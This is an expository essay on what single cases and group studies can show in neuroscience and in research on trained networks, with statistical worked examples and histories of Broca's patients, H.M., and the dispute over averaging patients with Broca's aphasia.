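# Single-case and group-level evidence in neuroscience and in research on machine learning models

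## What one case can show and what takes many

A scientist who wants to know how a brain or a mind works can study one individual closely or many individuals less closely. In a single-case study, the researcher analyses the results from one person, animal or trained neural network without pooling them with results from others. In a group study, the researcher draws a conclusion from an average or a correlation over many individuals. Case studies have a long history in neuroscience, but most current work in psychology and brain imaging averages over a group. Researchers who try to work out how machine learning models compute their answers face the same choice.

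A common view is that single cases suggest hypotheses and group studies then test their generality, meaning how far a finding holds for individuals nobody has studied. Leading neuropsychologists disagreed, holding that a single patient can test a theory. Much of the disagreement depends on what kind of claim the researcher wants to support.

In machine learning, the individual is a model instance, which is one trained network with a particular architecture, training data and final weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Changing only the seed produces a different instance.

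### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a researcher stimulates a region of the brain and measures whether people react faster. The researcher might conclude that stimulation can speed up a person's reactions or, more boldly, that it speeds up everyone's. The researcher might also estimate the effect's prevalence, which is the share of people who respond (say, 60%), or its average size across the population (say, a 20-millisecond drop in reaction time).

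One case is enough to prove that something can happen, provided the researcher has ruled out chance and coincidence in that individual. Fries and Maris (2021), in *What to do if N is two?*, give the example of a talking dog. No journal editor would ask for a second dog before accepting the report. One such case can also refute the claim that something always happens. For example, a single person whose reactions reliably fail to speed up is a counterexample to the claim that everyone's do. But an effect may be present and too small for the experiment to detect, so the refutation needs enough data to make a hidden effect implausible.

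One case gives very little information about prevalence. A person who responds shows only that the share of people who respond is above zero, and a person who does not respond shows only that it is below 100%. One case also gives little information about the average effect, because it supplies a single value and does not show how widely the effect varies between people.

Statistical inference cannot prove that an effect occurs in everyone, no matter how many cases show it, as Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015) point out in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*. At best, a researcher could test whether more than about 99% of the population has the effect, and a study of ordinary size would have very little chance of showing this. Allefeld and colleagues propose instead calling an effect "typical" if most of the population has it.

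The prevalence of an effect in a population can be high even when the average effect is zero. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, simulated 50 people whose true effects varied around a population mean of exactly zero, with 500 trials for each person. A test of the population mean correctly found no effect. Yet 32 of the 50 people individually showed a statistically significant effect, where chance alone would produce two or three. Positive and negative effects had cancelled out in the average. Ince and colleagues estimated a prevalence of 62%, with a plausible range from 47% to 76%. They do not claim that such balanced effects are common, only that the usual test of an average does not rule them out.

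A prevalence figure also depends on the experiment that produced it. In another of their simulations, the population mean was above zero, but each person completed only 20 trials, and 11 of 50 people reached significance. Almost every simulated person had some true effect, but 20 trials were too few to detect most of these effects.

A study of many people may still show only that an effect can occur. Allefeld and colleagues found an example in brain imaging. Researchers often train a classifier, a program that predicts from a person's brain scan which of two things that person was looking at, and then test whether its average accuracy across a group exceeds the 50% expected from guessing. True accuracy cannot be below 50%, because brain activity cannot carry less than no information. The true average is therefore above 50% even if only a small minority of the population has informative scans.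 A significant result supports only the conclusion that some people have the effect, although researchers commonly read it as evidence about people in general.

### Case reports, experiments on one subject, case series and groups

Studies differ in more than the number of individuals. In a case report, a researcher describes what happened to one individual, often after an injury. Becker (2023), in *The benefits of single-subject research designs and multi-methodological approaches for neuroscience research*, notes that such studies may involve no manipulation, or a single before-and-after comparison. That leaves the cause of any change uncertain. If a patient improves in the week a treatment begins, the treatment may have worked, or the patient may have been recovering anyway.

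A single-subject experiment deals with this problem by switching a condition on and off repeatedly in the same individual. Becker asks for at least three rounds, in the pattern ABABAB, where A is the control condition and B the treatment, with several measurements in every phase. If unrelated drift were equally likely to push the measurement up or down at each of the five switches, all five changes would go in the predicted direction only once in 32 times. Real data don't fit this calculation exactly, because successive measurements on one person resemble each other, and order or fatigue can mimic a treatment effect. The design fails when the treatment can't be undone, as when a person keeps a learned skill after the training stops. In such cases Becker recommends starting the treatment at different times for different behaviours, provided the behaviours are independent of one another.

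In a case series, the researcher gives several individuals the same tests and analyses each person's results separately instead of averaging them. The series might show that seven of nine patients have a pattern and two do not. A group study produces an estimate for the population but does not show such exceptions. Some group studies compare people who receive a treatment with people who do not, while others put every participant through both conditions and average the differences. Even the second design does not establish the effect in any one participant, because a single change of condition may coincide with something else in that person's life.

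Lundh (2024), in *Person, Population, Mechanism*, describes the problems that arise when researchers use population data to answer questions about individual persons. A randomised trial can establish that a psychological treatment raises the probability of recovery, but it gives little guidance on which patients benefit or what helped a particular patient. Lundh still defends population research against critics who would remove it from psychology altogether. Intensive study of one person cannot show whether a risk factor has become more common, because that is a question about a population.

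### Becker's order of work

Becker explains most clearly how single-subject and group research might fit together. A researcher first isolates an effect in one individual by repeated switching, then repeats the experiment in other individuals and settings, chosen to differ in ways that might matter, until the effect fails to appear. The researcher then adjusts the conditions until the effect returns, and compares the successes with the failures to work out what it depends on. A group study, or a hybrid of the two designs, comes only after enough of this work, to test how widely the resulting explanation holds.

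This gives the single case a stronger role than the common view does. The work on individuals produces the hypothesis and also tests cause and effect, and its failures begin to show the limits of the finding before any group study starts. Normand (2016) had defended much the same order seven years earlier, in sharper terms, in *Less Is More*. Normand argues that generality is established case by case and that group comparisons come last, for practical questions such as how well a therapy will work when health services deliver it on a large scale. Normand also warns that an average may describe nobody. If one person's performance rises steadily and another's goes up and down in cycles, the average of the two curves matches neither.

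Becker supports the proposal partly with historical examples. Alan Hodgkin and colleagues repeatedly varied the conditions on single squid neurons in their classic experiments on electrical signalling, and researchers established the basic facts about human circadian rhythms by switching light conditions for individual volunteers. These successes were picked out afterwards, so they do not show how often early work on one subject leads nowhere. Starting with one subject may also be impossible unless the effect is large enough to see in one individual and stable enough to switch on and off.

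### More people or more trials

A researcher with a fixed budget has to decide how to divide it between people and trials (single repetitions of a task). Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020), in *Power Contours*, start from the fact that results vary for two reasons. People truly differ from one another, and each person also varies from trial to trial. It follows that for N people with the same number of trials each,

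variance of the group mean = (between-person variance) / N + (within-person variance) / (N × trials each)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true population average. The table gives the standard error for four ways of allocating 1,000 trials when the standard deviation is 1 between people and 4 within each person.

| People | Trials each | Standard error for each person's own effect | Standard error for the population average |
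|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.0 | 0.13 |

If all the trials are run on one person, the researcher knows that person's effect very precisely but the population average hardly at all. More trials on that person would not improve the estimate of the average, because the first term of the formula would stay at 1. The researcher also could not calculate that value from these data, because one person's results can't show how much people differ. Spreading the trials across fifty people makes the estimate of the population average about five times more precise and the estimate for any one person about seven times less precise.

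For estimating the population average, testing more people is always better than running more trials per person when the total number of trials is fixed. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion about statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, but adds an important exception. In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word is printed, and they are faster when the word names that same colour. This plausibly holds for everybody. If every person's effect runs in the same direction and the average effect is small, people cannot differ much, so the between-person term is also small, and a researcher can test fewer people with more trials each and lose little power.

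The ratio in the worked example is realistic. Baker and colleagues reanalysed eight datasets, from reaction times to brain scans, and found more variation within people than between them in all eight. In a reaction-time experiment on attention, the standard deviations were 151 milliseconds within people and 41 between them. A study of that effect could reach the customary 80% power with more than 20 people and fewer than 10 trials each, or with 8 people and more than 50 trials each. Either design could detect the average effect, but only the one with more trials per person would give a usable estimate of each person's effect.

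### Fixed and random effects

How a researcher should analyse data from several individuals depends on the same distinction. A fixed-effects analysis treats the individuals in the study as the only ones of interest and counts only the variation within them. A random-effects analysis treats them as a sample from a population and adds the variation between them. In the example with fifty people, a fixed-effects analysis gives a standard error of 0.13 for the average of those fifty, while a random-effects analysis gives 0.19 for the population average. A researcher who reports the smaller figure as if it applied to the population overstates the evidence. *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) makes the general point that leaving out the differences between people produces p-values that are too low.

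Neurophysiologists constantly have to generalize from few animals, because ethics and cost limit how many monkeys they can use. Fries and Maris report a saying in the field that "One monkey is an anecdote, two monkeys are perpetual truth." They think the saying is wrong about the second monkey. If a laboratory pools 60 neurons from one animal with 40 from another, the conclusion applies only to the neurons of those two animals, not to monkeys in general. A random-effects test with two animals is possible in principle but nearly useless. If the firing rate doubles in the first animal, the rate in the second has to rise by between 85% and 115% for the test to reach significance. Even a larger rise would make the result non-significant, because the two animals would differ too much.

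Fries and Maris conclude that journals should accept studies of one animal if the researchers limit their claims to that animal. A laboratory that wants to generalise should then plan a separate study, usually with at least five animals. Fries and Maris base their argument on statistics and animal welfare, and they arrive at the same order as Becker, with one case first and then a group.

### How many exceptions can stay hidden

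Agreement between individuals does support a claim about prevalence, and it is possible to work out how strong a claim. Suppose that a share q of the population lacks an effect. The chance that n randomly drawn individuals all show it is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times. The largest q that still leaves this chance at 5% is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At 95% confidence, up to 95% of the population may lack the effect after one positive case. After ten positive cases out of ten, up to 26% may still lack it. Researchers need 59 positive cases without an exception to lower that limit to 5%. *Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments* (2017) applies the same reasoning to infections in laboratory animals. If ten animals out of ten are healthy, up to roughly 30% of the colony may still be infected (this is an approximation, and the exact formula gives 26%). Lowering the limit to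 1% takes 299 healthy animals out of 299.

These figures assume that every positive result is correct. Fries and Maris allow for false alarms by using conjunction analysis, which Friston and colleagues published in 1999 to estimate how typical an effect is from the number of individuals who each show it. If the false-alarm rate is 5% per animal and every animal tested is positive, two animals show only that at least 18% of the population has the effect. With three, the minimum rises to 34%. It takes five to claim a majority, nine to claim 70% and thirty to claim 90%. For a single animal that only just passes the 5% threshold, the minimum is zero.

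In *Extensive sampling for complete models of individual brains*, Naselaris, Allen and Kay recommend dense sampling, collecting many hours of data from each of a few people so that each brain can be modelled separately. They hold that a second or third person is enough to test whether a complete model of one brain generalises. By the bound above, even if three people agree, up to 63% of the population could differ. But Naselaris and colleagues also rely on earlier evidence. Many features of the visual system, such as the orderly map of the visual field on the brain's surface, recur across people and even across species, which makes widespread exceptions unlikely before anyone collects new data. This argument is reasonable for vision but weaker where researchers have no such record, and Naselaris and colleagues themselves recommend large samples for questions about how people differ.

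The bound also depends on random sampling, and patients who happen to reach a particular clinic are not a random sample of any population. Trained networks can be sampled randomly. Ince, Kay and Schyns (2022), in *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*, note that researchers can estimate prevalence for deep neural networks as they do for people, although never from one individual. Ten networks trained by the same recipe from randomly chosen seeds are a random sample of the networks that recipe produces. If a circuit (a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation) appears in all ten, the limit of 26% applies as it stands. It applies only to networks trained by that recipe, because a different architecture or set of training data makes a different population.

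## The patients Tan and H.M., and how their lessons were checked

Louis Victor Leborgne, whom his fellow patients called Tan, spent twenty-one years in a Paris hospital able to say little except that syllable. The surgeon Paul Broca examined his brain in 1861 and linked his loss of speech to damage in the left frontal lobe. Henry Molaison, whom scientists called H.M. during his lifetime, lost the ability to form lasting new memories after a brain operation in 1953. Textbooks often trace the modern study of speech and memory in the brain to these two patients. Later researchers scanned both brains and studied other people with related damage, so we can check how much of each original claim held up.

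### Broca's test of an existing theory

The idea that speech depends on the frontal lobes was older than Leborgne's case. The physician Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud had defended it with a large collection of autopsies, and his son-in-law Ernest Auburtin was arguing for it in Paris in early 1861. Thiebaut de Schotten, Dell'Acqua and colleagues recount in *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* (2015) that Auburtin had experimented on a man who had shot himself in the forehead. When Auburtin pressed lightly on the exposed frontal lobe with a blade, the man stopped speaking mid-word. His speech returned when Auburtin stopped pressing.

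According to the theory, anyone who loses speech while keeping their intelligence must have frontal damage. Frontal damage could still leave speech intact, because an injury might miss the part that matters. Patients who kept talking despite damaged frontal lobes were therefore consistent with the theory, but a single speechless patient with healthy frontal lobes would have refuted it. Auburtin publicly promised to abandon the theory if anyone showed him such a patient.

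A few days later Leborgne arrived on Broca's ward with a gangrenous leg. In *Remarks on the Seat of the Faculty of Articulated Language* (1861), Broca describes inviting Auburtin to examine the dying man and state his conclusion before the autopsy. Auburtin said that the damage must have begun in a frontal lobe. Broca still had doubts about the theory but proceeded as if it were true, since "this was the best means of putting it to the test." The case that founded the field therefore tested a prediction, which counts against the common view that single cases only suggest hypotheses.

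Leborgne answered almost every question with "tan, tan" and a gesture, though when angry he could also produce one swear word. He understood most of what people said to him and could tell the time from a watch. When Broca asked how many years he had been in the hospital, he correctly answered 21 by opening his left hand four times and then holding up one finger. Broca argued from such observations that producing speech is a separate faculty, because it can fail while the abilities closest to it survive. Neuropsychologists now use the term dissociation when one ability is impaired and another is spared. However, Broca's testing was informal, and Leborgne was feverish, left some questions unanswered and wrongly claimed to have children. Later researchers also found that many patients with similar speech problems struggle to understand complex grammar.

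Leborgne died six days after his admission. At the autopsy Broca found a cavity the size of a hen's egg on the left side of the brain. It had destroyed parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, the insula (cortex hidden in the fold between those lobes) and part of the striatum, a deeper structure. The whole brain weighed 987 grams, almost 400 less than average for a man of Leborgne's age.

With so much tissue missing, Broca used the order of the symptoms to work out which part of the damage had taken away Leborgne's speech. Leborgne lost only his speech at first. Ten years later his right arm became paralysed, and later his right leg. Broca thought the disease was a softening that had spread slowly from one point. The greatest loss of tissue was in the third frontal convolution, the lowest of three long folds on the side of the frontal lobe, so he concluded that the disease had probably begun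 there. He attributed the paralysis to the softening reaching the striatum.

This reasoning depends on the damage having spread slowly. Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues attribute the damage to a stroke, which can destroy a large area of tissue at once. If much of the cavity formed this way, the site of the greatest loss does not show which part of the damage took away Leborgne's speech.

Broca considered it "extremely probable" that speech depends on the frontal lobes, but he thought there were still too few well-described cases to prove it definitively. He would not say whether speech depended on one convolution or on the lobe as a whole, and asked other doctors to record exactly which convolutions were damaged in their patients.

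### More patients and the left hemisphere

A few months later Broca met Lelong, an 84-year-old man who could say only five words after a stroke. One was "tois", a mispronunciation of "trois" (three), which he used for every number. The autopsy again showed damage towards the back of the left third frontal convolution. Broca now wrote with more confidence that an intact third convolution seemed indispensable for speech.

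Other doctors then brought Broca more cases. According to Dronkers, Plaisant and colleagues in *Paul Broca's historic cases* (2007), he had realised within four years that most of the damage was on the left. In 1865 he published his claim that speech depends mainly on the left hemisphere. Marc Dax, another French physician, may have suggested this earlier.

Leborgne's case alone could not have supported the claim that speech depends on the left hemisphere. If the two hemispheres mattered equally, a single patient's lesion (an area of damaged tissue) would be on the left half the time, but eight speechless patients in a row would all have left-sided lesions only once in 256 times. Eight such cases are therefore much stronger evidence than one, provided the reporting is unbiased. Doctors who have heard the claim may be quicker to send in cases that fit it. Later evidence has supported Broca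 on this point for most people, although a minority, more often left-handers, rely on the right hemisphere or on both.

### Rescanning the preserved brains

Broca preserved the two brains in alcohol for a museum without cutting them open, so he could describe the damage on the surface but little of the damage beneath it. Critics soon objected to his account, and in 1906 Pierre Marie argued that damage to deeper structures could cause the kind of speech loss Broca had described, without any injury to the third convolution.

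Dronkers and colleagues scanned both brains with MRI. Leborgne's damage ran far deeper than Broca had been able to see. It had destroyed the insula and the entire length of the superior longitudinal fasciculus, a large bundle of nerve fibres that connects the front of the brain with regions further back. In places the left hemisphere was only half as wide as the right.

Lelong's case was more informative because his stroke had done less damage. The stroke had spared his insula, though it had shrunk with age like the rest of his brain. But the scans showed small lesions in the same fibre bundle that Leborgne had lost. Both men therefore had damage in at least two places, the back of the third frontal convolution and the fibres underneath. Damage to either place, or to both together, could explain their speech loss, and these two cases could not show which. Lelong was also a poor test case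 because he had suffered from dementia for eight years before his stroke and only the left half of his brain survives.

The scans also showed that neither man's damage matched what anatomists now call "Broca's area", two neighbouring parts of the inferior frontal gyrus (the modern name for the third convolution). Leborgne's worst surface damage was further forward, and Lelong's stroke had destroyed only the rearmost portion of the area. Broca had pointed to a broader region, and both lesions fall within it. A modern study that finds no effect of damage to "Broca's area" therefore tests a narrower claim than the one he made.

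Dronkers and colleagues concluded that damage to the surface area alone would probably have caused milder problems. They based this on other patients, including a series that Jay Mohr and colleagues published in 1978. People with damage confined to Broca's area are often mute at first but tend to recover within weeks, whereas Leborgne never regained his speech.

Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues later estimated which connections Leborgne had lost by laying his lesion over a map of nerve fibres from 129 healthy adults. The lesion covered 77% of one branch of the superior longitudinal fasciculus and 60% of the long segment of the arcuate fasciculus, another pathway involved in language. It also covered about half or more of several other tracts on the left. The estimate assumes that Leborgne's fibres followed the same paths as a typical modern volunteer's. Even if accurate, it cannot show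 which of the severed connections he needed to speak.

### How lesion-symptom mapping works

To separate the effects of neighbouring structures, researchers need patients whose damage differs. In 2003 Elizabeth Bates and colleagues introduced voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping, a method for comparing many such patients at once. A voxel is a small cube of a brain scan, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel.

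The researcher marks the damaged tissue on each patient's scan, then uses software to stretch or shrink every brain to fit a standard template, so that a given voxel refers to roughly the same place in everyone. For each voxel, the researcher compares patients who have damage there with patients who don't, using their scores on a test such as fluency of speech. Suppose 20 of 60 patients have damage at some voxel and average 50 points on the test, while the other 40 average 60. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10, the 10-point difference is about 3.7 times its standard error, which would be unlikely to occur by chance at a single voxel.

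Repeating the comparison at each remaining voxel produces a map of where damage goes with poor performance. The map as a whole needs a stricter threshold, because 5,000 of 100,000 voxels would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. One advantage of the method is that researchers do not have to sort patients into syndromes or choose a region of interest beforehand. Bates and colleagues found that poor fluency went most strongly with damage to the insula and to the nerve-fibre tissue (white matter) further back in the hemisphere.

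A larger sample does not automatically fix one weakness of the method. Strokes follow the branching of arteries, so neighbouring areas tend to be damaged together. If damage to a fibre tract causes the speech problem, the map may also highlight the cortex above it, because few patients have one injury without the other.

### Testing Broca's area in 134 stroke patients

Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in *Damage to Broca's area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome after stroke*. From a large patient database, they selected 134 right-handed people who were at least three months past a left frontal stroke that had spared the speech regions further back in the brain. They measured the percentage of each of nine regions that the stroke had destroyed, instead of testing voxel by voxel. Each patient described a picture aloud, and the score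 reflected the number of appropriate words, grammar and speed. A score of 60 or below counted as impaired.

Broca's area appeared to matter when the researchers analysed it without the neighbouring regions, as the traditional account would predict. Damage to its two parts, areas 44 and 45, together explained 19% of the variation in scores, and area 44 was a strong predictor. But when the researchers added the neighbouring regions and allowed for the total size of the lesion and the patient's age, area 44 no longer predicted the scores. The only region that did was white matter just above the insula, around the front part of the arcuate fasciculus. Leborgne had largely lost this part of the tract, which is also known as the third branch of the superior longitudinal fasciculus.

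A simpler calculation with only these two regions shows how the association with area 44 arose. Each coefficient below is the change in speech score, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in damage.

total association = direct association + (link between the two kinds of damage × effect of tract damage)

−0.44 ≈ −0.09 + (0.63 × −0.55)

About four-fifths of the apparent effect of damage to area 44 came from the tract damage that accompanied it. The rest was not statistically significant. A non-significant result can mean that a study was too small, so Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues also compared how probable the data were if damage to area 44 made a difference and if it did not. After they accounted for tract damage, the data were more than eight times as probable if it made no difference.

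The harm from tract damage might still come from cutting Broca's area off from the rest of the brain. If so, destroying the area itself should be at least as harmful. To check this, the researchers compared small groups of patients with lesions of similar size, counting a region as damaged if the stroke had destroyed more than 20% of it.

| Region damaged | Patients | Average speech score |
|---|---|---|
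| Area 44, tract mostly spared | 7 | 62.9 |
| Tract, area 44 mostly spared | 7 | 55.4 |
| Both | 8 | 55.5 |

The patients with damage to area 44 scored in the normal range on average. Those with tract damage did not, and additional damage to area 44 made no visible difference to their scores.

These comparisons rest on very few people. Only eight of the 134 patients had substantial damage to area 44 with the tract mostly spared, and the researchers excluded one of them when matching the groups for lesion size. Every patient with damage to Broca's area also had damage to at least one neighbouring area. The researchers needed a large database mainly because informative patients are rare.

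The evidence against a lasting effect of damage to Broca's area is stronger than the evidence for an effect of damage to the tract. The p-value for the tract was 0.008, but the researchers had tested eight regions together without correcting for the number of tests. The simplest correction, multiplying by eight, gives 0.064, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues argued that a correction would be too strict because earlier work had already linked all the regions to speech. They also couldn't separate the effects of damage to the front part of the arcuate fasciculus from those of damage to its long segment, because strokes nearly always damage both. Measuring the percentage of a region that is damaged can also miss the effect of damage to a small but crucial spot within it.

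The sample's average score was 61.8, just inside the normal range, so few of these patients can have been as badly affected as Leborgne. The study shows what predicts ordinary lasting speech problems after a frontal stroke, but it is weaker evidence about what causes an almost complete loss of speech.

### Evidence from brain surgery

Some neurosurgeons replied that they had known this for years. Surgeons had removed tumours along with parts of Broca's area, and the patients' speech problems had been temporary. In their *Reply*, Lorca-Puls, Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues (2021) welcomed the evidence but did not think it settled the question. A tumour may grow slowly enough for other regions to take over speech before the operation, whereas a stroke damages the brain suddenly. The surgical cases also did not show whether damage to Broca's area matters when the surrounding areas are damaged too.

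Surgeons can also stimulate the brain of an awake patient with a weak current and see whether speech stops. In a study of 165 patients by Matthew Tate and colleagues, stimulating Broca's area rarely stopped speech. This method can mislead, because the current can spread along fibres to distant regions or be too weak to disturb the region underneath. Stroke studies have different problems, such as neighbouring regions dying together. Such different errors are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer, so agreement between the methods is stronger evidence than another study of the same kind would be.

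Another group of surgeons proposed that the end of the arcuate fasciculus was the real speech production area. Lorca-Puls and colleagues rejected this as repeating the old mistake. They argued that no single speech area exists, because speech depends on several regions working together. The later and much smaller study *Mapping spoken language and cognitive deficits in post-stroke aphasia* linked Broca's area and the tissue next to it to non-verbal problem solving in patients with lasting speech problems. A role in problem solving would be one way for Broca's area to contribute to speech without being specialised for it, but the sample was too small to establish this.

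As Broca claimed, speech depends mainly on the left hemisphere in most people, and the lower frontal lobe helps produce it. But his inference that the most visible damage in two patients caused their permanent loss of speech has not held up.

### H.M.'s operation and what it took away

Molaison began having epileptic seizures at age ten, and by early adulthood they were severe and drugs could not control them. His surgeon, William Scoville, had been removing tissue from the inner part of the temporal lobes in patients with psychosis, and had noticed that the operation reduced seizures in two women who also had epilepsy. Recordings of Molaison's brain activity showed no single source for his seizures, and Scoville decided to operate on both sides.

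The seizures improved, but Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events and facts. Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues write that he could hold information in mind for about 30 seconds but lost it once his attention moved on. His intelligence was unharmed, and most of the general knowledge he had before the operation remained stable until at least 2000. The psychologist Brenda Milner later found that he could still learn some new skills. Over several days, he improved at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, though he did not remember practising.

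*The Long View of Language Localization* attributes the influence of patients like H.M. to the purity or severity of their symptoms, the stability of their condition and their willingness to take part in research for years. H.M. fitted this description unusually well, which is part of why he was valuable to researchers.

### The series behind the famous case

Scoville and Milner's 1957 paper on H.M. was a case series, though he is often remembered as a lone case. Milner had tested him alongside other patients of Scoville's, most of whom had had similar operations for psychosis. The comparison was useful because the operations differed in how far back the removal went.

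Patients had lasting memory problems when surgeons had removed tissue on both sides of the brain as far back as the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in the temporal lobe. The problems were worst after the largest removals. A patient who had lost only the tissue in front of the hippocampus, including the amygdala, had no lasting memory problem, and neither did one who had lost most of the hippocampus on only one side. These comparisons suggested that H.M.'s amnesia came from damage to the hippocampal region on both sides, rather than from temporal lobe surgery in general.

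The series had two weaknesses. Severe psychosis made some of the patients difficult to test, which is one reason later researchers concentrated on H.M. The surgeon also had to pass through the amygdala and nearby cortex to reach the hippocampus, so nobody in the series had damage to the hippocampus alone. Broca's patients posed the same difficulty, since they too had lost adjacent structures together.

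### Separating the hippocampus from its surroundings

In 1986 Stuart Zola-Morgan, Larry Squire and David Amaral helped with this problem by describing R.B., who had developed amnesia after complications of heart surgery cut the blood supply to his brain. They tested his memory for several years and examined his brain after he died. The main damage was a loss of cells in the CA1 field of the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, while the surrounding cortex was largely intact. R.B. had clear and lasting difficulty forming new memories, but his amnesia was less severe than H.M.'s.

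R.B. showed that damage to the hippocampus alone can impair memory. R.B.'s amnesia was milder than H.M.'s, which suggested that H.M.'s had a further cause. Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues draw this conclusion from patients with selective hippocampal damage, and attribute H.M.'s additional memory loss to damage to the cortex around his hippocampus.

Experiments on monkeys could test this properly, because researchers could choose what to remove. In a standard task, a monkey sees an object and must later pick a new object over the familiar one to get a reward. In 1978 Mortimer Mishkin reported that monkeys did badly after losing both the hippocampus and the amygdala, but were only mildly affected by losing just one of them. This seemed to show that the amygdala mattered for memory. Zola-Morgan, Squire and Amaral later damaged the amygdala while sparing the cortex around it, and found no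 such memory problem. Damage to the surrounding cortex did cause severe problems, and the earlier operations had injured this cortex on the way to the amygdala.

The monkey studies thus corrected an inference that the human cases could not, since no ethical surgeon would remove one structure at a time from healthy people. The studies needed only small groups of animals. The correction depends on memory working similarly enough in monkeys and humans, and the cases of R.B. and H.M. gave some reason to believe that it does.

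### Children with early hippocampal damage

H.M. had grown up before his operation, so his case left open whether someone could acquire general knowledge without a working hippocampus. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, dating from birth or childhood. They could not reliably remember the events of a day and needed constant reminders about appointments. Yet they had attended ordinary schools, learned to read and write, and acquired normal or nearly normal factual knowledge.

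Vargha-Khadem and colleagues concluded that the hippocampus is needed mainly for remembering events, and that the surrounding cortex can support much of the learning of facts. This changed the view drawn from H.M., who had great difficulty learning new facts as well as remembering new events, but had also lost much of that cortex. Squire and Zola objected that the young people might have learned facts through what remained of their memory for events. The cases show that a person can learn many facts despite early hippocampal damage, but an adult with the same damage might not, because a young brain may reorganise in ways that an adult brain cannot.

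### What remained in H.M.'s brain

For decades researchers relied on Scoville's account of how much tissue he had removed. MRI scans in 1992 and 1993 showed that he had removed less than he estimated. According to Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues, the scans showed that H.M. was missing about the front two centimetres of the hippocampus, most of the amygdala and all of the entorhinal cortex, which carries much of the information from the rest of the cortex to the hippocampus. The back of the hippocampus and parts of the nearby cortex remained, but they could not support normal memory.

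Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues laid H.M.'s lesion over their map of healthy fibres, as they had for Leborgne. The most affected tract, which connects the right temporal and frontal lobes, had lost only about 17% of its volume. The lesion covered 7% of the fornix, the main bundle leading out of the hippocampus. Damage to the fornix alone causes milder amnesia than H.M. had, so these disconnections may have added to his memory loss but are unlikely to explain it.

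After H.M.'s death in 2008, Jacopo Annese and colleagues cut his frozen brain into thin slices and reconstructed it in three dimensions. In 2014 they confirmed that a substantial part of the hippocampus had survived on both sides, while the entorhinal cortex was almost entirely missing. It was therefore wrong to say that H.M. had no hippocampus. The remaining tissue may have been useless because it had lost most of its input, but a post-mortem cannot show how well it worked while he was alive. The team also found a small, previously unknown lesion in the left frontal lobe.

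Later research upheld the main claim of 1957, that damage to the inner temporal lobes on both sides can cause severe and lasting amnesia while leaving intelligence intact. But researchers had to revise how much of the effect they attributed to the hippocampus itself and which kinds of memory they thought depended on it.

### Larger numbers or more informative patients

Duff, Morrow and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Patient Registries to Advance Basic and Translational Research*, describe how the field responded to the objection that single patients are too idiosyncratic to support general conclusions. Universities built registries of people with stable brain lesions, so that researchers could compare patients who had damage in the same place with matched patients who did not. Patients grouped by lesion location often perform quite similarly. Damage to the inner temporal lobes, for instance,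 is consistently associated with memory problems, which is good evidence that H.M.'s amnesia was not peculiar to him. But even patients with similar damage and similarly poor memory differ in whether they can hold a job or live independently, and no one could have predicted that variation from H.M.'s case.

Registries therefore helped to establish generality, but the corrections to the two founding claims came mostly from patients whose damage differed in a useful way. A second patient with exactly H.M.'s operation would have strengthened the evidence that the amnesia was general, but would not have helped to separate the role of the hippocampus from that of the surrounding cortex. R.B. helped to separate them because his damage was narrower. Similarly, a thousand stroke patients who had all lost both area 44 and the tract beneath it could not have shown which loss mattered. Researchers working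 with monkeys needed only a few animals because they could make the lesions they wanted, whereas Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues needed a large sample because they had to search for the right lesions among the strokes that happened to occur.

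## The dispute over averaging patients with Broca's aphasia

Patients with Broca's aphasia speak slowly and with effort, and many drop small grammatical words and word endings, a symptom called agrammatism. They usually follow ordinary conversation, so for more than a century neurologists and psychologists regarded the condition as mainly a disorder of speaking. In 1976 the psychologists Alfonso Caramazza and Edgar Zurif reported that such patients also misunderstand certain sentences, notably passives such as "the rider was kicked by the horse". Kean, in *Recent Advances in Neurolinguistics*, describes their two 1976 papers as the most cited of several with similar findings.

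A decade later Caramazza argued that researchers who want to learn how the normal mind works should not average over patients with Broca's aphasia. Zurif defended the practice, and the dispute lasted nearly twenty years. Much of it came to depend on how individual patients score on passive sentences.

### Caramazza's argument for single patients

Neuropsychologists routinely infer how an undamaged mind is organised from how a damaged one performs. In *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, Caramazza (1986) asked what has to be true for that inference to work. Coltheart, in *The assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology*, names the four assumptions Caramazza proposed, any of which could turn out to be false.

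| Assumption | What it means | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fractionation | Brain damage can impair one part of the cognitive system and spare the rest | Damage weakens everything a little, so patients fail hard tasks and pass easy ones |
| Modularity | The system consists of separate components with separate jobs | The components depend on each other so heavily that losing one changes how the others work |
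| Transparency | A damaged system is the normal system with something missing, and nothing new added | The patient develops a new way of doing the task |
| Universality | All healthy people share the same basic cognitive system | The patient's mind was unusual before the injury |

*Botallo's error, or the quandaries of the universality assumption* (Bartolomeo, Seidel Malkinson and de Vito, 2017) quotes a more exact wording of the universality assumption, which Caramazza and Max Coltheart gave in 2006. They assumed that within a given domain, such as grammar, there is "no qualitative variation" in how the cognitive systems of people without brain damage are built. On this assumption, healthy people may differ in speed or accuracy, but they have the same components, connected in the same way.

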